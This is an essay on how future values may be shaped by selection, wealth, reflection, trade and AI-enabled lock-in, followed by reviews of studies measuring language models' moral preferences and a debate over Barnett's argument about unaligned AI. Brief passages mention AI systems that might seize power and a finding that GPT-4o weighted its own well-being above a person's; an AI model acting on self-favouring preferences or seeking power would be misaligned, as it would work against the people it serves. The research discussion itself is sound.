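Organizations, colonies and fortunes can also grow at different speeds. *Predicting what future people value* recommends two papers on this question, Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) and Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Both consider futures in which competition favors those who devote the least to anything except expansion. In Hanson's paper, colonists race outward through space. Suppose half of the colonies at first are compassionate and use some of their resources for their inhabitants' well-being, so they launch eight ships for every ten launched by colonies that focus only on expansion. After ten rounds, there are 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, compassionate colonies for each of the others. The compassionate share has fallen from 50% to about 10%, though no colony has changed its values.

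This depends on nobody stopping the competition. Bostrom proposes coordination on a scale large enough to control it, for instance through a world government. It also depends on compassion being a disadvantage at every step, which Paul Christiano disputes in *Why might the future be good?* (2013).

Christiano agrees that selection will shape future values but thinks it favours patience rather than self-interest. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. The altruist can expand now and be generous later. People who want to enjoy things soon lose out, because they use up resources that others invest. On this view, the most influential people in a thousand years will have got their values from people today who care about what happens that far ahead.

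One reason this hasn't already happened, according to Christiano, is that animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them drives that happen to make them multiply. Another is that people can't copy their values reliably. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose ordinary values gradually pull it away from its founder's aims. Christiano expects selection to act on values much more directly once people can build machines with chosen values.

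The mathematics of patience is compound growth. Suppose patient altruists own 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows at 3% a year, while everyone else's grows at 2%. After t years,

altruists' wealth ÷ everyone else's wealth = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.03 ÷ 1.02)^t

The altruists own half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.03 ÷ 1.02) = 4.595 ÷ 0.00976 ≈ 471 years

They reach 10% after about 246 years. A one-point advantage is therefore enough in principle, but it has to last for longer than most states and nearly all private fortunes have. Small changes to the example make a large difference:

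| Change to the example | When the altruists own half |
|---|---|
| No change | After 471 years |
| They give away an extra 0.5% of their wealth each year | After about 940 years |
| They give away an extra 1% each year | Never |
| A tax takes half of everyone's growth | After about 930 years |
| A 1% annual wealth tax is shared out equally per person | Never |
| 1% of their wealth passes each year to people without their values | Never |
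| 0.1% of everyone else's wealth passes each year to new converts | After about 220 years |

Altruists gain influence only by postponing the help they want to give, and they lose this advantage if they start giving generously.

A wealth tax that takes the same percentage from everyone does not affect the ratio if the government spends the money. If the government instead divides the money equally among everyone, and the altruists are 1% of the population, their share of wealth levels off at about 9%, because by then they pay far more in tax than they get back.

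Conversion has the largest effect of the three. The altruists' advantage disappears if about a quarter of their wealth goes to heirs who don't share their values in each thirty-year generation, which doesn't seem like a high rate. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey twice, the number endorsing only consequentialism fell by roughly a fifth in eleven years. That may be chance, but a growth advantage of one percentage point a year would offset only about half of such a loss. Conversion in the other direction, even at a rate far too low for most surveys to detect, would cut the waiting time by more than half.

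Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, makes a further objection, that patient people needn't be kind. Religious fanatics, ultra-nationalists and ethnic supremacists also care what happens in a thousand years. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average:

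change in share = share × (the group's rate − the average rate)

In one run, altruists with roughly Christiano's values start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, one group of fanatics starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to a peak just above 20% and then falls. At the peak, the equation gives the fanatics about half of the population. The altruists' share grows only while most of their rivals are slow, and it falls once the slow group has shrunk and they are competing mainly with the fanatics.

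Crawford accepts that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep such an advantage permanently, and chose the rates only to show what could happen. A defender of Christiano can add that careful thinkers are better at achieving their aims and more willing to cooperate. But fanatics have often spread quickly in frightening times, and they are more willing to seize power by force. Crawford also doubts that patient altruists would beat even ordinary short-sighted people. Politicians with no interest in the distant future make decisions that affect it, while people who worry about it may hesitate because they know how badly a drastic step could turn out.

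The selection arguments together make it unlikely that the distribution of values will stay the same for a thousand years. They don't show which values would prevail, and that depends on rates that nobody has measured.

### Whether wealth leaves a surplus for moral aims

People's behaviour could also change as they got richer, even if their values stayed the same. Most people want good things for themselves and for others. Additional goods for themselves tend to matter less and less to them, since a tenth house adds less to someone's life than the first. This decline is much slower for goods that go to others, because the thousandth child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. As people get richer, more of each extra dollar should therefore go to others.

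A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. Let x be what a person spends on themselves and y what they give away, both in thousands of dollars a year, and suppose they try to maximize

ln(x) + y ÷ 100

When they already spend x thousand dollars on themselves, spending another thousand is worth about 1/x to them, while giving away a thousand is worth 1/100. They therefore keep the first $100,000 and give away the rest. With an income of $100,000 they give nothing, with $1 million they give 90%, and with $1 billion they give 99.99%. Their preferences are identical in all three cases, but someone who surveyed their spending at the lowest income would have classed them as entirely selfish.

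Real billionaires don't behave like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse put total billionaire wealth at around $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, billionaires could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some plan to give much more when they die, so the annual figure may understate their generosity. But American giving has stayed flat, and people whose household income rose became more self-interested, which also suggests that people don't become more generous as they get richer.

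The formula fails partly because some self-interested desires have no limit. If two rivals each own a billion dollars and want the finer art collection, they might each spend 90% of their money trying to outdo the other. Doubling both fortunes would leave them in the same positions, with the same reason to spend 90%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people in a very rich future might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or might value two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand. Better technology would also give people more ways to spend on themselves.

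Defenders of the argument can reply that billionaires are still poor compared with people who might one day divide up a galaxy, and that some wants that look endless today may turn out to have limits. That is possible, but the argument then no longer rests on how people behave today. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the altruistic share of spending to rise, but they don't think the argument shows that most resources will go to altruistic ends. They are more confident that, as people become very wealthy, spending will shift towards the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, which may be selfish or ideological.

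### Whether people would agree after reflection

Some philosophers hope that future people, with more time and better advice, will work out what is good and pursue it. If they do, the present distribution of moral views would be no more useful for predicting their values than early opinions about the shape of the Earth were for predicting what people believe about it today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call this outcome "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Their motivation would have to lead them to change course if they learned that something else would do more good. A woman who gives to the poor because she cares about them may keep giving even after learning this, so her kind of motivation would not be enough.

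Some expect moral views to converge because people already agree on so much. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, because they expect different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is little evidence of what people ultimately want. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both fund hospitals. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a disaster.

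Much present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the American government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views haven't had time to diverge, and may do so as they reflect more.

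Past moral progress is another, weaker ground for hope, because modern people judge progress by modern values. Anyone looking back would find that history had been moving toward their own views. The record is also mixed by utilitarian standards, since factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much past progress happened because people who suffered discrimination organized, protested and went on strike. Chickens, people who don't yet exist, and artificial minds designed never to complain can't do this. Past progress may therefore be a particularly poor guide to how much future people will care about the beings that utilitarians, unlike most other people, count equally.

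Advice from superintelligent AI systems might remove errors of fact and logic, but only if people wanted the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would still buy the present. They might prefer an adviser who doesn't question their loyalties, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

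MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence considers two possibilities. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may well be strange and demanding. People could discover them and not care, or avoid finding out because they suspect that knowing would oblige them to make sacrifices. If there are no such facts, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would want to fill the universe with different things, although a survey would count them as agreeing.

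Professional philosophers provide a rough test of whether reflection leads to agreement. They have thought about ethics more than most people, and no theory has a majority among them. An optimist can answer, following Bostrom, that human brains may be badly suited to philosophy, so a few centuries of human work show little about what better minds would conclude. This is a fair reply, but accepting it means discounting the only direct evidence on either side.

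### Trade between people who disagree

An extremely good future may not require people to agree. If they want different things, a minority can get much of what it wants by bargaining, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely route to such a future.

Suppose a future society has 1,000 galaxies to divide. Total utilitarians hold 1% of the claims, or 10 galaxies' worth. Everyone else wants a comfortable life close to home and has almost no use for the distant galaxies. The utilitarians could offer all their claims near home, plus their labour or inventions, in exchange for 900 distant galaxies. Both sides would be better off by their own standards, and a view with 1% of the influence would shape 90% of the territory. An influence-weighted share would not reflect this trade, because it is calculated as if each group used only its own resources.

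The bargain depends on the others not wanting distant galaxies. If they want them for shrines, art or copies of themselves, the utilitarians must give up more to get them and may end up with little more than their original ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in 100 people is an altruist of the right sort, about 10 in 100 of the people whose wants keep growing with resources will be. Superficial similarity can make a bargain harder. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

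One use of resources can sometimes serve two views. People who value only pleasure and people who value mainly wisdom might together create a society that is both very happy and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would work for views that each require the most efficient possible use of every resource, because the best arrangement under one view would probably be close to worthless under the other.

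Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob is worse off than if Alice had never existed. If bad outcomes count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the benefit of trade. Majority rule can also block trade, since voters may ban something they only mildly dislike even if a minority values it enormously.

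MacAskill has revised his estimates as he worked through these arguments. When he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and then changed it to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgments that nobody can check, but a tenfold revision by someone who studies the question full-time gives an idea of how uncertain any such number is.

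### If values stop changing

All of these processes need time, and they might not have enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to run institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. If that happened, later trends in moral attitudes would hardly matter.

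Their reasoning starts from why values drift now. Rulers die, successors interpret their wishes differently, and officials pursue aims of their own. Digital systems don't have to age, and people can copy them exactly. Keeping several copies and correcting each by majority vote makes accidental changes very rare. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is

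3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 1 in 80 million. No family or church passes on its values with anything like this accuracy. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it gives no protection against a flaw that all the copies share.

Storing a goal is easy, but it's harder to apply it in situations that nobody foresaw and to keep the systems that carry it out loyal. Finnveden and colleagues discuss both problems, along with natural disasters, hostile rivals and alien civilizations. As an example of an unforeseen situation, a rule written in 2050 about "the welfare of citizens" would need interpreting once there were a billion copies of one citizen. One solution is to preserve the original decision-maker as well, perhaps as a digital mind that later institutions can consult.

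Critics can object that this argument assumes developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which is an unsolved problem. Lock-in would also require an institution strong enough to defeat all challengers, since one successful rebellion would end the lock-in. Showing that lock-in is possible does not establish how likely it is. People who value reflection might refuse to fix their values, or might fix only a few rules meant to keep later choices open.

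Lock-in would also change what a survey can predict. Suppose 4% of people are utilitarians. If everyone gets an equal share of control, utilitarians direct 4% of resources. If one randomly chosen person takes over, there is a 4% chance that a utilitarian directs all resources and a 96% chance that utilitarians direct none. The average is the same in both cases, but the second outcome depends on chance. The possibility of trade also depends on the size of the ruling group, because someone in the group has to hold a view before anyone can bargain for it. In a random ruling group of ten, the chance of at least one utilitarian is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. In a group of a hundred, it is 98%. Real ruling groups aren't random, and the people who reach them probably want power more than most people do.

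Slower processes also deserve less weight the sooner lock-in is likely to come. With a 2% chance of lock-in each year, the chance of avoiding it for the 471 years that patient altruists needed in the earlier example would be less than 1 in 10,000. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would be about 62%. A forecaster who expects lock-in this century should therefore give the most weight to the present values of people likely to hold power, and very little to compound growth.

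Crawford argues that altruists who think carefully about the long run are slower to take drastic steps, because they are more aware that they could be wrong about the effects and about their own values. If that is right, whoever permanently sets the values of the future will probably have fewer doubts than they do. And if careful altruists did act first, they might preserve a view that they would have abandoned after another century of thought.

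## Tests of the moral views of language models

Surveys of people can't show what AI systems value, but researchers can ask the systems many of the same questions. Most have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can give a model the same questionnaire hundreds of times, so large experiments are easy to run, but interpreting the answers is harder.

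### How training gives a model its views

A language model acquires its dispositions in two main steps. It first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human text. The text contains many kinds of moral opinion, so the model learns to continue both a utilitarian's essay and a priest's sermon. The developer then trains it further toward behaviour the developer has chosen, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

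The second step can move a model a long way from the people whose text it learned. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards preferred answers but also penalizes the model for departing from what it learned in the first step. If training works perfectly, the result for any two answers is

new odds = old odds × e^(r ÷ β)

where r is the extra reward for one answer over the other and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model would give a utilitarian answer 4% of the time after the first step, and r is four times β. The odds are then multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, and the utilitarian share rises to 69%. If the developer rewards the opposite answer by the same amount, the share falls below 0.1%. In this example, the developer's choice matters far more than how common the view was in the text.

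Some developers publish the values they want their models to have. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic rules out a few actions whatever the argument for them, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. It also wants Claude to avoid even white lies. A strict utilitarian would accept exceptions to both rules if the consequences were good enough, so Anthropic isn't trying to make Claude a strict utilitarian.

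A model may not learn the values its developer intends. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models examples of a user's choices in which a value always came with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose the option that avoided harm and used formal language. The researchers then offered options that had either the value or the surface feature, and asked the models which the user would choose. The models followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature otherwise. When instructed to follow the value, they did so more often, but still less than half the time. The examples were in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that training fails in the same way. It could, because the raters' choices used in training also mix moral content with style.

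### The Greatest Good Benchmark

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to fifteen models from seven developers in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025). The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few studies have measured both components of utilitarian thinking as carefully.

Because a model might favour a particular number or position on the scale, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They asked for each of the nine ratings ten times under every version, for a total of 540 answers per model. Averaging over the versions cancels some of the bias, but it can also hide the fact that a model gives the same answer whatever the question. If a model always answers 7, its answers count as strong agreement on the normal scale and strong disagreement on a reversed one.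 If the two scales are used equally often, the average is 4, which looks like a neutral opinion.

A model that answers inconsistently can be identified by the spread of its answers. If half the answers were 1 and half were 7, the standard deviation would be 3. Falcon 40B came close, with 2.76 on impartial beneficence. Marraffini and colleagues discarded measurements that varied this much and kept 25 of the 30 (two components for each of fifteen models). They chose the cut-off by eye, so a stricter standard might have removed more.

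Here are some of the averages, on the scale from 1 to 7:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Ten of the 14 models with usable scores for beneficence, or concern for strangers, scored significantly higher than lay people. Nine of the 11 with usable scores for acceptance of harming people for the greater good scored significantly lower. A more utilitarian model should score higher than lay people on both components, but only Yi 6B did so significantly.

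The high beneficence scores came mostly from smaller models. GPT-4 scored almost the same as lay people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below them. If larger models are a better guide to future systems, the benchmark gives little reason to expect those systems to show unusual concern for strangers. Rejection of instrumental harm was more widespread across the models, although Claude 3 Opus scored only slightly below lay people on this measure.

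Nine statements are few, so Marraffini and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 110 new ones. Three experts on utilitarianism reviewed them, and 90 remained after corrections. Nine models rated the new statements, and their average ratings differed from those for the original statements by at most 0.8 points. The human comparison is weaker because it relies on the 282 people in Kahane and colleagues' second sample. However, Marraffini and colleagues cite a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries that found similar averages, 3.88 for beneficence and 3.38 for harm.

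### A narrower range of values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of moral views in people's and language models' answers, which averages don't show. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had replied with a verdict and their reasons. Ten models judged rewritten versions of the same dilemmas, each answering as many times as there were human replies.

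The researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and autonomy. The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of all mentions, compared with 35.2% for the humans' ten most common. Nine values were on both lists, so the models' reasons mostly drew on common human values, but did so much more often. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of mentions in the models' reasons and 5.5% in the humans'.

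The models' verdicts were also less varied than the humans'. When nearly all the humans agreed, the models agreed with them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. The difference would be 50 points if humans split evenly and a model always gave the same verdict, so the models were about two thirds of the way to complete uniformity.

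For a forecast about minority views, this narrowing is a bigger problem than a shifted average. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people are utilitarians, and a model trained on the writing of all 1,000 always gives the majority's answer. The utilitarian share has fallen by only 4 points, but the view has disappeared. If a model overstated support for every view by 4 points, a forecaster who knew this could subtract the error. But if a model always gives the majority's answer, a forecaster can't tell from its answers whether the minority was 4% or 40%. In the earlier example of dividing up galaxies, the small group of utilitarians also bargained for the resources it wanted, which a missing minority can't do.

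Part of the gap comes from comparing many people with ten models. A thousand answers from one model are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a survey of a thousand people, so some narrowing is expected. There is also some evidence that models from different developers have similar values, which would limit the variety across models. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) tested six American and Chinese models on 18 dilemmas, and all six rated outcomes based on care or virtue as most moral and marked down libertarian ones.

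Models can produce a wider range of values when prompted to. When Russo and colleagues included values drawn from human replies in the prompt, the models' agreement with the human verdicts increased by 64.3% and the variety of their values by 13.1%. The narrow range is therefore partly a default, though most users will still get it.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

A model's questionnaire score is hard to project if the model has no consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 models to choose between two events at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

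They then gave every event a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average μ and a variance σ² because choices vary. The predicted chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0.5 and each variance is 0.125, the number in brackets is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

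Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities estimated from a model's choices between some pairs of options predict its choices between other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. More capable models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more alike. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text causes this convergence.

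Critics have questioned how much forced choices can show. If the options are presented in both orders, a model that always picks the first one will choose each option half the time, just like a model that considers them equally good. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found large biases toward one position in the order in several models and had to remove them statistically. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead lets models answer "equal" or "depends", so that they don't have to pick an option when they have no preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' economic choices were coherent about risk and return but changed with details of the question that should not matter.

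In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether newer models have coherent preferences. They took 100 of the original events and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might describe a law that protects endangered species more and more fully. A model then compared each version with each of 30 other events. If its preferences are coherent, making an event more desirable should never make the model less likely to choose it.

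Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the sequences passed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, when it could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning, below the 74.3% of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, so coherence did not always rise with model size. Sequences about religion and personal freedom failed most often, and those about human life and other species failed least often.

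These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. A sequence has six steps, and a single dip fails it. If each step independently had a 92% chance of avoiding a dip, only about 61% of sequences (0.92⁶) would pass. A model can therefore make mostly consistent choices and still often fail the strict test. A model can also pass without strong preferences, because a flat sequence counts as a success. Opus 4.6's choices changed little as the versions improved, which may have helped its score.

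The study also compares a model after each of the two steps of training, which is rare. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time after the first step alone and 79.5% after further training. This gap is weak evidence that the second step creates coherent preferences, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the first version from its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two versions were about equally consistent.

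### How much weight models give themselves

Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4o was somewhat selfish, because its choices put more value on its own well-being than on that of a middle-class American. They calculated this by fitting a curve for each kind of beneficiary:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

The ratio between two beneficiaries comes from finding how many units for one have the same utility as a given amount for the other. Small differences in the curves can produce large ratios. Suppose two beneficiaries have the same a, and their values of b differ by 0.46. If a is 0.2, one unit for the first is worth e^(0.46 ÷ 0.2), or about 10 units for the second. If a is 0.4, which means that utility responds more strongly to quantity, one unit for the first is worth only about 3.2. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model's utilities respond weakly to quantity, rather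 than that the model places very little value on one beneficiary.

The same caution applies to the finding that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. The models were asked which state of the world they would prefer, and were not told that choosing one group would cause the other to die.

It is also unclear how a model interprets "you". In some of the events, "you" receive a coffee mug or $5,000, which are useful to a person but not to a chatbot. A model trained on human writing may choose as a person would, in which case its apparent selfishness partly imitates human selfishness.

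Results from dictator games suggest the opposite. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play the dictator game and several other economic games. Where the chatbots differed from typical human players, they tended to be more generous and cooperative. The researchers estimated that the chatbots acted as if maximizing the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. Andreoni and Miller would have classed such a player as wanting the largest total payoff, as a utilitarian would.

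When a chatbot gives away half of an imaginary $10 in a dictator game, it loses nothing it could have used, whereas human players take home what they keep. The game is therefore closer to a survey of the model's principles for dividing money than to a measure of its self-interest.

### Whether stated preferences predict conduct

A better test gives the model a task it could do differently depending on its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

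The models did not write better for the outcomes they preferred. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome chose the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The judges were also language models, but they could detect differences in quality, since telling a model to try hard raised its win rate to 76.8%.

The models therefore could have done better work, which rules out the simplest explanation of the result. What the sponsor would fund also affected their work. When it was something generally harmful, they produced worse work than when the prompt mentioned no cause, and won only 40.5% of comparisons. Their effort seems to depend on a broad aversion to harm, probably from training, rather than on their finer rankings of good causes. The models may also have given the sponsor's promise little weight because they treated it as fictional.

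Preferences are better at predicting what models recommend. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice on where to donate and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Tests of stated values may therefore help predict the advice people get from chatbots, but be much less useful for predicting what an AI system would work toward on its own.

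### Changes in wording, date and version

Before anyone can compare an answer with conduct, the answer has to stay the same when the question does. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four of the company's models from 2024 and 2025. These are the percentages of answers that endorsed the sacrifice:

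| Model | Switch, original wording | Switch, case described | Footbridge, original wording | Footbridge, case described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

The original wording named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o often refused to answer or gave no clear answer. Once Himmelreich described the case, it always chose to pull the lever, so its 14% under the original wording reflected caution about giving advice more than moral objection. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, were no more utilitarian than the others about the lever, but they were more likely to favor pushing a man off a footbridge when the prompt described the case.

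GPT-4o mini's answers are harder to interpret. It endorsed pushing the man in 92% of answers when asked whether this was "morally permissible", but almost never when asked whether the user should do it. In the lever case, it answered "Yes" even when Himmelreich reversed what "Yes" and "No" meant. A researcher who used only the original lever question would have recorded its "Yes" answers as firm support for utilitarian sacrifice.

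GPT-4o's answers to a familiar question also varied less than philosophers' answers do. In both of the cases described, the model sided with the majority of philosophers and never gave the minority's answer.

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model version and wording were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. The 16-point drop is larger than the 9-point drop that Antoniou and colleagues found among older Americans between 2014 and the pandemic.

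*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models endorsed more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas when they discussed them with each other than when they answered alone, though the pattern varied between models. If future systems mostly work in teams, testing one model at a time would understate how often they endorse sacrificing someone.

Marraffini and colleagues asked their questions only in English. They warn that models' moral judgments may vary between languages, so the scores may not apply to answers in Hindi or Arabic.

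The largest changes can come when a developer replaces a model. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 5.82 on impartial beneficence, well above the human average, while its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 3.15, below the average. The difference is about 2.2 times the standard deviation among lay people. In Lersch's long panels, people moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, though the measures differ, so the comparison is rough. A forecaster who expected the second model to show as much concern for strangers as the first would have been wrong.

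## Whether human views predict the values of AI systems

If one version of a model is a poor guide to the next, tests of today's models can't settle what later systems will value. Some people therefore reason from human views instead. In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that because few humans are utilitarians, unaligned AI might serve utilitarian aims about as well as humans would.

### Barnett's argument

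Barnett takes total utilitarianism as his standard and compares a future in which AI systems share human preferences with one in which they don't. His argument has five premises:

1. Total utilitarians care how much well-being exists, not whose it is, so it isn't bad in itself if AI systems don't share human preferences.
2. Few humans are total utilitarians, and many hold views that conflict with total utilitarianism.
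3. People spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, and would go on doing so if aligned AI made them rich.
4. AI systems trained largely on human writing would share human moral concepts, even if they didn't share human preferences.
5. Such systems would probably be conscious, so they could have well-being of their own and care about it.

Barnett concludes that unaligned AI systems need not be less utilitarian than humans, and could be more so. A total utilitarian would then have no clear reason to favour work on alignment. He puts the chance that such work does harm by utilitarian standards at more than 30%, though he supports it because it would benefit people alive today.

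One of his examples of conflicting human views is the wish to preserve nature. Data centres built on protected land might support huge numbers of conscious AI systems. Aligned AI would respect the wish to leave the land alone, while AI systems less attached to nature might build the data centres. A total utilitarian could prefer that they be built.

Surveys and spending records support the premises about humans fairly well. The premise about training is weaker than it looks, because a system can learn a moral concept without acting on it. Barnett accepts this. The premise therefore shows that utilitarian AI is possible, but not how likely it is. Barnett also guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average person, but in Marraffini and colleagues' benchmark it was no more utilitarian than lay people on either component of utilitarianism.

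Much depends on what counts as unaligned. Barnett means the systems companies would build if nobody did much more alignment research. Companies would still train these systems to behave acceptably, and he compares the systems to employees who don't share their employer's goals but fit in at work. One critic might well agree with Barnett about such systems, but would call them a fairly successful case of alignment. Another critic was more interested in AI systems that had seized power, which could differ a lot from ordinary products, much as coup leaders differ from ordinary employees.

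### Why some humans are utilitarians

The critic who questioned Barnett's definition also asked why any humans are utilitarians. Part of the reason seems to be that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. AI systems may lack these, and a very different mind will probably lack many other human traits too. The critic therefore argued that such a mind should, on average, be less utilitarian than humans.

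Barnett answered with an analogy: humans aren't obsessed with building pyramids, so there is little reason to think that aliens or AI systems would be less interested in them than we are. Barnett added that a pyramid is a simple structure that many civilizations might think of, and that creating good experiences is a similarly simple aim, at least for beings that have experiences. The critic thought AI systems probably would build fewer pyramids, since humans may have built them for reasons that wouldn't apply to AI. The critic also pointed out that some humans want as much well-being as possible, but no one seems to want as many pyramids as possible.

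A mind is more likely to think of an aim if the aim is simple, but no more likely to adopt it. For example, nobody aims to make as much helium as possible, even though that aim is very simple.

Barnett's case for conscious AI relies partly on octopuses. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it may arise in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. The critic suspected that this might hold only for minds that evolved. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may be one way to do both. AI developers can separate learning from acting. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model according to a score for its performance, but the model doesn't receive that score as an input. The critic gave about a 20%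 chance that something like this is right, but said the number was made up.

They also disagreed about empathy. Barnett expects AI systems to be good at predicting what others feel, because this is useful, but concedes that they may not share those feelings. He doubts that sharing them matters much, citing anecdotal evidence that some people with less of this kind of empathy seem more drawn to utilitarianism. Kahane and colleagues' results support him only in part, because people with more empathic concern were less willing to cause harm but more impartial. Nearly everyone in a human sample also has some empathy, so correlations among humans are a weak guide to minds with none.

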